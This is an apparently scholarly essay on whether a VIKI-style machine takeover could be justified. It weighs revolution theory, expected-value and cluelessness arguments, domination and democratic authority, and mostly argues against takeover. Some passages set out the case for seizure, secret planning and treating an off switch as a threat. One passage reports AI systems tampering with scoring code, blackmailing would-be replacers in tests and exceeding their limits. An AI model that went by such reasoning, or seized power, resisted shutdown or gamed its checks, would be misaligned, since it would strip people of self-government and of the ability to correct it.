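The obvious objection to persuasion is that people would die while the machines waited. In the invented example, a ten-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, but a peaceful handover at the end would avoid 50 million transition deaths. Trying persuasion first would therefore save lives on average if it had more than a 20% chance of success, even if the machines seized power when it failed. If robot rule instead saved 5 million lives a year, ten years would be too long to wait, but a one-year attempt would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of success.

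A machine might also avoid persuasion because people who learned of its plans could probably switch it off, and this may well be why a real VIKI would act in secret. But this reason shows that the machine expects people to refuse, not that the takeover is necessary to protect them.

Each part of the takeover would also have to be necessary. If VIKI knew that a nuclear war would begin next week and that no government would listen, it might have to disable the missiles, but it would not have to take over the courts and schools.

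### Who may act for the people

Immanuel Kant thought no revolution could have rightful authority. People disagree about their rights, and anyone who enforces his own view of them imposes his will on everyone else. Kant concluded that only a public authority above the parties may enforce rights. The state is that authority, so people have a duty to put up with even an "unbearable abuse of supreme authority".

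VIKI overthrows existing public authorities because of its own interpretation of the First Law, which is the kind of private judgement Kant objected to. That holds even if, as a defender of robot rule could say, a computer is exactly the impartial authority he wanted because it has no family, property or nation to favour. Kant also held that people must obey the new government once a revolution has succeeded, so on his view they would be wrong to overthrow VIKI even though it was wrong to seize power. Few philosophers now accept his ban on revolution, which would forbid even the victims of a murderous regime to rise against it.

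John Locke thought that revolution could be justified because he saw government as a trustee of people's natural rights. A government that violates those rights breaks the trust, and the authority to protect them returns to the people, not to whoever would do the job best. So even if every government had broken its trust, VIKI would not inherit their power. Locke also left it to the people to judge whether a government had broken its trust, while VIKI makes that judgement itself.

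A third view suits VIKI much better. The theologian Nigel Biggar suggests that rebels can represent a people without an election if they are committed to the common good and act appropriately to achieve it. A view like this is appealing because oppressive regimes rarely allow anyone to elect the opposition. The objection in the encyclopedia's entry is that caring about someone's good and being able to promote it gives no authority over that person. An accountant who would manage your savings better than you do still can't move them to another bank without asking you. Overriding competent adults' choices for their own good is paternalism.

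But people can authorise a revolution in advance, much as a patient can say who should make medical decisions if she becomes unconscious. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 included a right to resist oppression, and a Turkish law allowed the army to depose a government that violated the secular constitution. A country could vote to let machines take control in a precisely defined emergency. This would answer much of the objection from authority, but it would leave open who decides whether the emergency has begun. Those seizing power may invoke the law themselves, as Turkish generals did in 1980.

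VIKI might claim that the First Law already gives it such a permission. But engineers wrote the law, and voters never approved it.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement of authority when a society has no institutions through which anyone could acquire it. The encyclopedia's entry mentions the condition that the revolutionaries must then create institutions through which people can give someone authority. To meet it, machines would at least have to hold a free vote on their rule and step down if they lost. Nothing VIKI says suggests that it would let people decide. Whether machines could acquire the authority to govern afterwards is a further question.

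Geras, who wanted a socialist revolution, accepted a similar limit. Johnson explains that Geras thought capitalism could be unjust enough to justify revolution even in a parliamentary democracy. But revolutionaries would first have to wait for the people suffering the injustice to act against it themselves, and then win majority support for a new form of democracy. VIKI acts without waiting for people to resist and without majority support.

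### Whom revolutionaries may kill

Geras turned to just-war theory for the limits he found missing in Trotsky. Just-war theorists had spent centuries working out whom soldiers may attack and how. Geras thought revolutionaries may likewise attack only the direct agents of oppression. Even against them, revolutionaries should use the least force that will work, and never torture.

This rules out Trotsky's practice of taking hostages. Trotsky defended it by pointing to the hostages' ties of class and family, a defence Geras called "awful". In *Once Again on Hostages*, Trotsky complained that his critics accepted the innocent deaths from shells and bombs in Spain but condemned the taking of hostages.

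Trotsky was right that supporters of a war accept some innocent deaths, but Geras thought he blurred the difference between killing people intentionally and killing them by accident. A gunner who aims at a barracks and hits a house would rather have missed the house. Someone who threatens to shoot a commander's wife needs her to make the threat. Proportionality still limits how many houses the gunner may risk hitting.

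Machines might obey these rules better than people do. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can let an opponent shoot first if its makers can replace its body. Some philosophers think weak rebels may hide among civilians between battles because they would otherwise have no chance against a regular army. This exception would not apply to robots strong enough to defeat every army on earth.

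Deciding who counts as a legitimate target would be harder, because VIKI accuses humans in general. Finlay argues that civilians who help to sustain an oppressive regime can sometimes be liable to attack, but philosophers disagree about how much help is enough. Even the case of a farmer who sells food to the secret police is disputed. If paying taxes or driving a car were enough to make someone an agent of human misrule, almost every adult would be liable to attack.

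The people who fought back would not be legitimate targets either, at least in a reasonably just democracy. In just-war terms, they would have a just cause because they would be defending their institutions against the robots' unlawful attack.

Geras thought revolutionaries may override the right not to be killed only when nothing else would avert an imminent and certain disaster, and that even then they would be doing wrong. This is stricter than a threshold based only on numbers. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction is neither imminent nor certain, however many expected deaths it adds up to. VIKI claims to be certain, but people in the middle of a fight are poor judges of whether they face an emergency that suspends the rules. A machine that had already decided to take power would have the same conflict of interest.

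### Approving some revolutions and not others

Suppose that two upheavals each kill 1 million people and later save 3 million. In one, slaves overthrow masters who work them to death and reject every appeal for reform. In the other, a private company seizes power in a democracy because it can run the hospitals better than the elected government. The numbers of deaths and lives saved are the same, but many people would approve of the revolt and condemn the coup. These judgments are consistent because the slaves have a just cause, no better way to end the killing, and every right to act for themselves, whereas the company could have offered to run the hospitals without seizing power.

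Premise 6 therefore works only against people who approve of revolutions purely because of the balance of lives, as Hobsbawm came close to doing in his answer to Ignatieff. A defender of robot rule would be restating premise 5 by replying that cause, consent and authority should not matter when so many lives are at stake.

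## Why promised long-run gains are hard to trust

A takeover would kill people in its first days, but most of the lives that are supposed to justify it would be saved decades or centuries later. Nobody knows how many people would die in the transition, but some almost certainly would, and nobody could undo those deaths. The gains depend on a forecast, and if it is wrong, people will find out only after others have died. The break-even formula also depends on the probability that robot rule will work, and that estimate is likely to come from whoever wants to seize power.

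### Caplan's two conditions

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test for such forecasts in a 2015 essay for Econlib. He begins with a case for violent revolution that he finds extremely tempting. The argument is that the government is a tyranny with a long list of documented crimes, that people have a right or even a duty to overthrow tyranny, and that only organised violence can do it. Opponents of revolution often play down the crimes, which makes them look like awful people. Caplan instead questions the right to overthrow tyranny. He argues that revolutionaries often commit horrifying crimes of their own, which they easily excuse because they are fighting a tyrant. They also tend to set up a new tyranny, because the contempt for human rights that produced the old one outlives it.

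He concludes that it is wrong to foment a revolution without strong reasons to believe that it will not lead to large new human rights abuses or replace one tyranny with another. By this standard he condemns the Arab Spring and most movements for colonial independence, including the American one. He thinks the largely nonviolent revolutions in the former Soviet bloc might pass. People there wanted to abolish particular policies, such as censorship and restrictions on emigration, much as Popper recommended fighting particular evils. They did not simply hand power to a new group and assume it would rule well.

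A takeover that killed 50 million people would fail the first condition however well the machines governed afterwards. VIKI's takeover in the film, with its injuries and curfews, does better on that condition. But it gives all power to one new ruler and relies on that ruler's wisdom, which Caplan warns against.

In a comment on the essay, a reader called Pajser objected that Caplan demands too much. Pajser wrote that it is enough to believe the new society will be significantly better, even if it is a tyranny that abuses human rights. Another reader, jb, asked why the improvement had to be significant. He imagined a society that beheads 10,000 people a year and will last another 100 years. If revolutionaries beheaded its 99 rulers and credibly promised to behead only 9,999 people a year, they would kill 99 people and save 100.

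Pajser is right about the worst regimes. Haiti's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the massacre of the remaining French colonists, made himself emperor and forced many former slaves to keep working on plantations. So the Haitian Revolution fails both of Caplan's conditions, but the alternative was a slave system in which deaths far outnumbered births. It would be too much to ask slaves to wait until they could expect a decent government.

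The beheading example is less convincing because it depends almost entirely on the word "credibly". If the new rulers broke their promise and beheaded 10,000 people a year, the revolution would have saved nobody. It is worth the deaths it causes only if the chance that they keep the promise for a century is above 99%. Jon Gunnarsson, replying to jb, added that revolutionaries are likely to vastly overestimate how good their new society will be, and that most revolutions fail. He thought people should therefore support only revolutions they expect to bring very large improvements. This is a better test than Caplan's. It would allow the Haitian Revolution, but it would require machines to show a gain so large that it would remain even if their forecast were seriously wrong.

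A group can overestimate the gains from a takeover without being vain or dishonest. Suppose twenty groups each estimate what a takeover would achieve, and their mistakes are too gloomy as often as too hopeful. The group with the most hopeful estimate is the most likely to act, and its estimate is probably too high.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even an unbiased forecaster could not predict very far ahead. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this fact against consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their consequences. In an example that *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) adapts from Lenman, a doctor working centuries ago saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Much smaller acts can matter as much, because even a few seconds' delay on the road can change who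 is born.

Lenman turns this into an objection to consequentialism, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and most consequences are unknowable, then people can hardly ever know whether an act was right. On this view, they couldn't know whether Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was wrong, because it changed who would be born from then on. But everyone can know that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

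Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the actual distant effects of an act neither fade away nor cancel out, though utilitarians have often hoped they would. A child born because of a chance delay will affect the world as much as any other child, and so will that child's descendants. Good and bad effects partly offset each other, but the remainder grows. Similarly, someone who steps forward when a coin lands heads and back when it lands tails will on average be about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses, and about 80 after 10,000.

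Expected effects can cancel even when actual ones don't. If Greaves helps an old woman across the road, a chain of accidents might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past might do so just as easily. Since she has no reason to think either is more likely, she should give them the same probability, and the two possibilities cancel when she compares the expected effects of helping and walking past.

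Lenman distrusts assigning equal probabilities in this way, because the result can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower when every colour is a separate option. Greaves accepts that assigning equal probabilities does not always work. She still thinks it is clearly right in the case of the old woman, and it would be odd not to help her for fear of dictators.

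Greaves's defence does not cover what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases there are some reasons to think that an option would have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think that they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives may affect the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.)

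Robot rule is a complex case. Machines that could not be bribed might keep the peace for centuries. But people might also forget how to govern themselves and be helpless if the machines broke down. The evidence for each possibility is different, so the two do not cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do.

Greaves considers whether people in this position should work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any forecast of robot rule's average yearly effect, from 3 million lives saved to 1 million lost. On the most permissive rule she discusses, an act is allowed unless some alternative is better on every forecast in the range, so both a takeover and leaving people in charge would be allowed. On the strictest, an act is forbidden if some alternative is better on any forecast, so both would be forbidden. Cluelessness alone is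 therefore not a reason to reject the takeover in favor of leaving people in charge.

Chappell's reply to Lenman is a stronger argument against a takeover, although he offers it in defence of utilitarianism. He argues that effects nobody can foresee give no reason for or against an act, so people should go by the effects they can foresee until someone gives them a reason not to. Saving a child still counts as saving one life, whatever else may follow. By the same reasoning, the foreseeable deaths in a takeover count in full, while benefits too distant to forecast add nothing. If forecasts are useful for at most 30 years, the invented takeover can be credited with saving 30 million lives, against the 50 million people it kills.

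### Tiny chances of an enormous future

Chappell allows that some acts, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, may have clearly good effects even in the very long run. VIKI would claim this exception for itself. The promised gains can then be so large that present deaths count for very little in comparison. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that the loss from an existential catastrophe would exceed the value of 10 million billion human lives, even if people never settled space. On that figure, killing 50 million people would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 200 million, and killing 4 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by 1 in 2.5 million.

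Most people want to reject the idea that a large enough gain can justify accepting a tiny chance of getting it, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a woman on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a probability 99.9% as high as the last. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, her chance of getting any more life is less than 1 in a billion trillion, and she dies that night.

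Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh large prizes against small probabilities has an unattractive feature. A reckless theory requires a person to give up a certain good, however great, for a minute chance of a big enough prize. A timid theory sometimes permits her to refuse any increase in a prize, however vast, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning it. A theory can avoid being reckless or timid only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Utilitarians who add up expected well-being without an upper limit are reckless about creating good lives.

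Some philosophers accept recklessness. A summary of Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" explains that people who reject it must either treat large and small prizes inconsistently or let their choices depend on absurdly small changes in probability. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* rejects recklessness because a reckless theory requires people to do things that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

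The case for a takeover relies on an enormous future, which is likely only if the danger of extinction stays low for a very long time. With a 20% chance of extinction in each century, humanity would complete only four more centuries on average. Removing the danger in this century alone would add just one. To secure millions of years, the machines would have to keep people safe for most of that time. Predicting that they could do so is far bolder than predicting that they could prevent a war next year.

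The huge number of possible future lives can also count against a robot takeover. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, a takeover that raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 200 million would cause an expected loss equal to another 50 million deaths. Nobody can estimate the effect of a world revolution that precisely, so nobody knows whether a takeover would raise or lower the expected number of future lives.

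In *The Hinge of History*, the Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2021) responds to Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who had suggested that people alive today may determine whether intelligent life spreads through the galaxy. Singer accepts that this could be true, but warns that viewing everything in this light can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and provide a reason for doing almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He writes that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, as the goal of a Thousand-Year Reich did for the Nazis. Singer does not accuse Karnofsky or his allies of planning atrocities, but he notes that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name either.

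Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the comparison unfair. One pointed out that critics could have said the same to the young Singer, since the suffering of billions of farm animals could also be used to excuse violence. Another wrote that a view can be dangerous without being false. Both are good points. Singer's warning is better read as advice about how to use such sums, since it does not show any error in the arithmetic. He recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future, such as relieving poverty and improving education. That would rule out the invented takeover, which kills more of the people alive at the time than it saves.

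### Judgement that power corrupts

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that a person who concludes that killing or seizing power would be for the best should distrust that conclusion. He bases this on a theory about evolution. Revolutionaries sincerely believe that they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then become corrupt themselves, even if they never planned to. Ancestors who sincerely denounced their chiefs and then enjoyed the benefits of being chief left more descendants, so people inherited both tendencies. Yudkowsky compares this to running on corrupted hardware, because the faulty judgement feels exactly like seeing the world as it is.

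Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so really would benefit the tribe. Without that last condition, which sounds perverse, every would-be ruler would claim to be the exception. He still considers himself a consequentialist. He thinks people who follow the rule will get better results than people who judge each case on its merits.

A would-be ruler's certainty that seizing power would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. Suppose it would help everyone in 1 of every 100 situations in which somebody considers it. He always recognises the good case, but also wrongly approves of 20 of the other 99. He will then be convinced 21 times, feeling equally sure each time, and be right once.

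Yudkowsky does not extend the rule to machines. He writes that a well-designed AI could be right to kill one person to save five, though he would expect a superintelligence to find a better option. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in such a machine. This seems to support VIKI's case, since VIKI has no relatives to enrich and gets no pleasure from being obeyed.

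But in the example it doesn't matter why the would-be ruler makes mistakes. A machine that wrongly approved of only 5 of the 99 bad takeovers would still be wrong about five times out of six when it was convinced a takeover was justified. Even if it approved of only one bad takeover, it would be wrong half the time. When justified takeovers are rare, a ruler's confidence is weak evidence unless its judgement is extraordinarily good, and a machine free of greed could still lack such judgement.

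Yudkowsky's exemption also covers only well-designed machines that make accurate estimates. People have to decide whether a machine meets that description, using the kind of judgement he tells them not to trust. VIKI would not qualify anyway, because its makers never intended the First Law to permit a coup.

Today's AI systems give a further reason for doubt. Yudkowsky was writing about code that engineers would design, whereas developers train today's leading systems on huge amounts of human writing, which includes many justifications for taking power. In tests from 2025, some advanced systems cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored their work. In invented scenarios, some tried to blackmail people who planned to replace them. Developers still reported in 2026 that systems sometimes went beyond the limits set for them. Artificial scenarios are weak evidence of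 what a system would do in government, and none of this shows that AI systems are generally hostile. But the cheating is relevant because a government of machines that was supposed to minimise deaths would probably also keep the records of who had died and why, and it could improve its score by changing those records.

A machine with no interests of its own can still serve the interests of the people who control it. If a company announced that its computer had predicted the end of humanity and needed emergency powers, granting those powers might make the company's owners the most powerful people on earth. The owners could choose what data the computer received and which of its forecasts to publish. Yudkowsky's rule would then apply fully to them.

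### A ruler nobody can remove

Many regimes that did great harm did not last. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after less than four, both to foreign armies. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, but after Stalin died, his successors released most of the prisoners in his camps. Human rulers grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may stop obeying them. These weaknesses have often limited the damage, though North Korea's regime has survived since 1948.

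Machines that ruled the whole world might face none of these limits. They would not grow old, a robot army would not refuse to shoot its neighbours, and no foreign country would be left to invade them. In the film, two people and a robot destroy VIKI, but a more careful machine would avoid that weakness. Engineers might build in an expiry date or an off switch, but a machine that had misunderstood its purpose could see the switch as a threat to humanity, for the same reason that VIKI sees human government as one.

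A small chance of permanent misrule can cancel the whole gain. In the invented example, robot rule saves an average of 1 million lives a year. If each rescued person gains 40 years, that is 40 million years of life for every year of robot rule. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the machines govern so badly that life becomes half as good for all 8 billion people, even if nobody dies of it. The expected loss is

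0.01 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 40 million

good years of life per year, which is exactly as large as the gain. The takeover then never makes up for the 50 million people it killed. If people could remove bad machines after 20 years, gains and losses would be equal for only those 20 years, and the takeover would break even after 70. The chance of failure is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether people can correct the mistake.

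Reasoning from tiny chances also counts against robot rule. Anyone who would accept 50 million deaths for a minute chance of a wonderful future should also accept almost any loss to avoid a minute chance of endless misery. Some people avoid reckless gambles on a wonderful future by supposing that extra happy years are worth less and less once there are enough of them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that this works for misery, because each additional year of a bad life seems as bad as the one before. A person could therefore consistently dismiss VIKI's promise of a vast future and still worry greatly about a small chance of permanent misrule.

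### The risk of waiting

Waiting also risks extinction, which is even more permanent than misrule. If human rule carries a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone, each year of delay in the invented example leads to an average of 5 million deaths. People who insist on near certainty before accepting any change would in effect be choosing those deaths.

But a delay also gives people time to make a later change safer, which matters because nobody could undo an irreversible takeover. With 5 million lives at stake each year, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the chance that the takeover kills everyone by more than 0.0625 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.93%. It is uncertain whether research could achieve that. The 0.1% danger under human rule is also uncertain, and a defender of robot rule can't treat that figure as known while dismissing permanent misrule as speculation.

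One of Singer's readers argued that failing to act can itself be an atrocity, and gave the example of rich countries that did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It is a good example, but the killing there had already begun, so outsiders could know that people were dying without forecasting the next century. Foreign troops could also have left after stopping the massacres.

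## Whether being ruled by machines would be a gain

If the forecast comes true, the machines will be in control and will prevent 2 million deaths a year, as they do in the invented example when robot rule works. Whether that outweighs the transition deaths depends partly on what life under the machines is like for the people they save and for everyone else.

### What machines might do better

The promise to prevent two million deaths a year is plausible. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted roughly 458,000 homicides in 2021. Wars have recently killed a few hundred thousand people in a bad year. Ending all three would prevent close to 2 million deaths. Nearly 5 million children under five also die each year, many from illnesses that doctors know how to prevent or treat, so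 machines might save more people by running clinics and water supplies well than by keeping the peace.

Machines would also have no families to promote and no use for palaces. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for 32 years, stole an estimated $5 billion from one of the world's poorest countries. People in democracies commonly resent self-serving rulers too, and The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026) raises the idea of replacing elected politicians with AI for that reason.

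MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that respect for the rule of law requires people to automate it as far as they can. The law is meant to have everyone live by the same principles, applied impartially. But human officials are biased and weak-willed, they get tired, and they can't work out everything their principles imply. Robots could apply the law without these failings. Fallible people would have to program them, but programmers can work slowly, away from the pressure of a real case, while colleagues and interest groups check the results for bias. No single robot would need to master the whole law, just as a police officer doesn't need to know how to be a judge. It would only have to do its own job at least as well as the person who does it now.

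MacIntosh admits that this works best if law consists of clear rules, as it mostly does for parking fines and income tax. On another view, law is a continuing argument about how to interpret ambiguous rules. In an earlier draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014), he suggests that machines might be able to handle that kind of law too. Hard cases often have several defensible verdicts, so a machine could in effect pick one at random and then assemble an argument for it from statutes and earlier cases.

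Applying a rule impartially doesn't help if the rule is wrong. From the mid-2010s until 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. Anyone who had worked for only a few months could appear to have claimed too much. Although the calculation involved no prejudice, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. A mistake in an automated rule can harm more people than a biased official can, because it can affect everyone the rule covers.

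MacIntosh is writing about law and weapons, and he does not defend a takeover. He imagines a machine that would kill or imprison unjust aggressors if nothing else could stop them, and would give other discontented people jobs, apologies and therapy, but he adds that no such machine exists. In the 2014 draft, he also keeps the highest level of decision-making subject to the will of the majority. He thinks machines with no interests of their own can apply and enforce laws but can't help choose the goals those laws serve. His argument would therefore let VIKI administer laws, with people still in charge.

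### Protecting people from themselves

VIKI tells people they are like children, whom the robots must save from themselves. The classic objection to this kind of paternalism is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force competent adults to do something only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. Adults usually know their own circumstances better than any official does, and care more about how their lives turn out. Mill also thought people develop their judgement and character by making choices, even if someone else could have chosen better.

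This objection applies to only part of VIKI's plan. Wars and murders harm other people, so Mill's principle allows a government to stop them. VIKI makes its plan sound paternalistic by speaking of humanity as if it were one person who keeps hurting himself, but a family sheltering from bombs is in danger from other people. A government that only stopped bombers and murderers would not be paternalistic in Mill's sense, though it would be if it also banned mountaineering to protect the climbers.

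Grau thinks complaints about paternalism are justified, but he says in a footnote that paternalism offends people largely because paternalists often don't have their subjects' best interests in mind. The film stipulates that the robots do. This answers Mill's worry that officials will choose badly, but his worry about what happens to people who never choose for themselves still applies.

Mill developed this second worry in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He argued that such a ruler would need superhuman abilities and would be "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill expected people to lose interest in public questions they could do nothing about, and to become less capable as a result.

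Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows what rule by machines might look like. Sledge, an inventor on a distant planet, has seen his discoveries lead to a devastating war. To prevent another, he builds robots called humanoids and gives them the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They spread from planet to planet without needing to fight, because people welcome free servants. In the town where the story is set, the humanoids soon do all the work. They forbid people to drive, cook or handle sharp tools, because someone might get hurt. A girl gives up the violin because the humanoids play it so much better. Sledge tries to destroy the machines and fails. They then operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. The main character, Underhill, is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded, and he assures a humanoid that he is happy so that it won't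 operate on him too.

The case against safety is harder to make than Williamson's story suggests, because his humanoids are built only to prevent harm. Machines built to promote well-being would let people cook. The girl's reason for giving up the violin is also weaker than it looks, since people still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people could flourish without work by spending their time on games and other pursuits they choose for their own sake. But machines built only to prevent deaths would have no reason to allow risky pursuits, and Underhill has no way to change his machines' goal.

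### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that being at someone's mercy makes a person unfree even if no harm comes of it. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still a slave, because the master could start giving them tomorrow. Pettit says one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Democratic laws interfere with people all the time, but they need not dominate anyone if citizens can effectively contest them.

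Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent machines. He begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Researchers have mostly asked how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the problem, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. A friendly machine might listen to people before it acted. But a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can also check it when its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a machine able to outwit them all.

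Sparrow holds that the machine would have to be unable to act against people. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not be enough, because it could still do so if it wanted to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he points out that fixed motives might also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests. People would also have a strong incentive to please the machine, as Underhill does when he says he is happy.

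Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would show that people should not want a perfectly good God to exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. He then compares two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one, people have an AI that can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can overrule them and stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Parents have this kind of power over their children, though Luck does not claim that adults are like children. He also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of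 ruler.

Luck is right that some domination can be worth accepting. But his example concerns people who are about to attack others, so it supports only a power to stop atrocities. A defender of robot rule could answer that such a power is hard to limit, because machines strong enough to stop every army could also do anything else. If so, people protected in this way would be dominated even if the machines never abused their strength. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so it would still matter whether the machines left most decisions to people.

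### Knowing better and having the right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He would reply "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to someone who claims power because of superior knowledge.

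Estlund's reason is that governments force people to obey, so the grounds for their authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and may suspect that even real experts have unnoticed biases. Wisdom still matters on his view. Democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and because people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wisest.

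Machines might avoid some of these problems. If they had governed for 50 years and deaths had fallen everywhere, it would be hard to still doubt their competence. But that record would not establish how much liberty people should give up to prevent one more death, and reasonable people would still disagree about it.

Estlund also thinks people can sometimes be under an authority they have refused. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured, and he refuses. Estlund argues that because his refusal is wrong, it doesn't release him from the duty to obey her. VIKI could say that people who refuse its orders in an emergency are like this passenger. That is a better argument than an appeal to superior intelligence, but it wouldn't justify permanent rule, because the attendant's authority ends with the emergency and never covers unrelated matters such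 as how the passenger spends his money.

Danaher extended Estlund's argument to machines in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government that relies on algorithms to collect and organise information and to shape or make decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the reasons for them, and that algorithms may reach good decisions in ways no human can follow. People could resist such systems, but they might lose real benefits. They could instead try to accommodate the systems by having people review the decisions, but reviewers can't do much if they can't follow the reasoning. Danaher was not optimistic about either approach.

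His worry applies to MacIntosh's machine that flips a coin and then writes a legal argument. The losing party would receive reasons, perhaps good ones, but not the reasons for the decision. Human judges may also reach a verdict first and justify it afterwards, as MacIntosh suggests. But in a democracy, people can appeal to other judges and vote for legislators who will change the law.

### Lost freedom in the utilitarian sum

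If people are miserable because they have no say in how they live, a utilitarian can count that misery as a harm. If each person the machines save gains 40 years, preventing 2 million deaths a year adds 80 million years of life for every year of robot rule. Shared among 8 billion people, that is 1% of a year each, or less than four days. If robot rule made the average life more than 1% worse, it would do more harm than good, even if the takeover had killed nobody.

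A smaller loss would delay the break-even point. In the invented example, robot rule makes up for the 50 million transition deaths after 25 years if it works. If it also made life 0.5% worse, the gain would halve and breaking even would take 50 years. If it made life 1% better, for instance by replacing cruel governments, the gain would double and breaking even would take 12.5 years. If human rule carries a 0.1% yearly danger of extinction and the machines remove it, they would prevent an average of 10 million deaths a year, and life could become almost 5% worse before the gain disappeared. Nobody can measure the value of self-government to within a few percentage points, so even a utilitarian who trusted every forecast would find it hard to say whether robot rule was an improvement.

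Critics think that counting freedom in this way misses what is wrong with losing it. If losing freedom is bad only because people feel worse, the machines can correct the problem by changing how people feel, as the humanoids do when they operate on Sledge. Some utilitarians would answer that well-being consists in getting what one wants, and that Sledge did not want the operation. This explains why the operation was bad for him, but it still treats his wishes as something to weigh against other people's. If an accountant secretly moved a client's savings and made her richer, many people would say that he had wronged her even if she never found out, because the decision was hers to make.

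### People who already live under rulers they did not choose

These objections are strongest in countries where people govern themselves. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived under autocratic governments in 2024. Robot rule would take few political rights from most of them. Someone in North Korea might reasonably prefer a machine that kept the peace and built hospitals to a dictator who runs prison camps, and it would be odd to tell him to refuse because the machine would dominate him. But over 2 billion people have some say in how they are governed, and a worldwide takeover would end that. The argument also depends on what people under bad governments would accept, which is for them to say, and most surveys come from richer and freer countries.

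Some polls find a good deal of support. In a survey of 2,500 European adults, a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions (Bischof 2019). In a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, 41% would support giving AI control of most public policy if it kept improving, and 49% would oppose this (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025). Fewer (35%) supported giving an AI authority over the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, which is close to VIKI's offer, and 56% opposed it. The questions first reminded people of their dissatisfaction with politicians, or of wars in progress, so true support is probably lower.

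Part of this support may come from dislike of particular rulers. In an experiment with about 2,500 Americans in 2024, *Ad Machina* found more support for letting AI set interest rates when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed the head of the central bank.

People support AI in government less when it would replace human decision-makers. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan for *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), and found more support in both countries for AI that helps members of parliament than for AI that decides in their place. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people in a 2020 German experiment consistently saw decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate.

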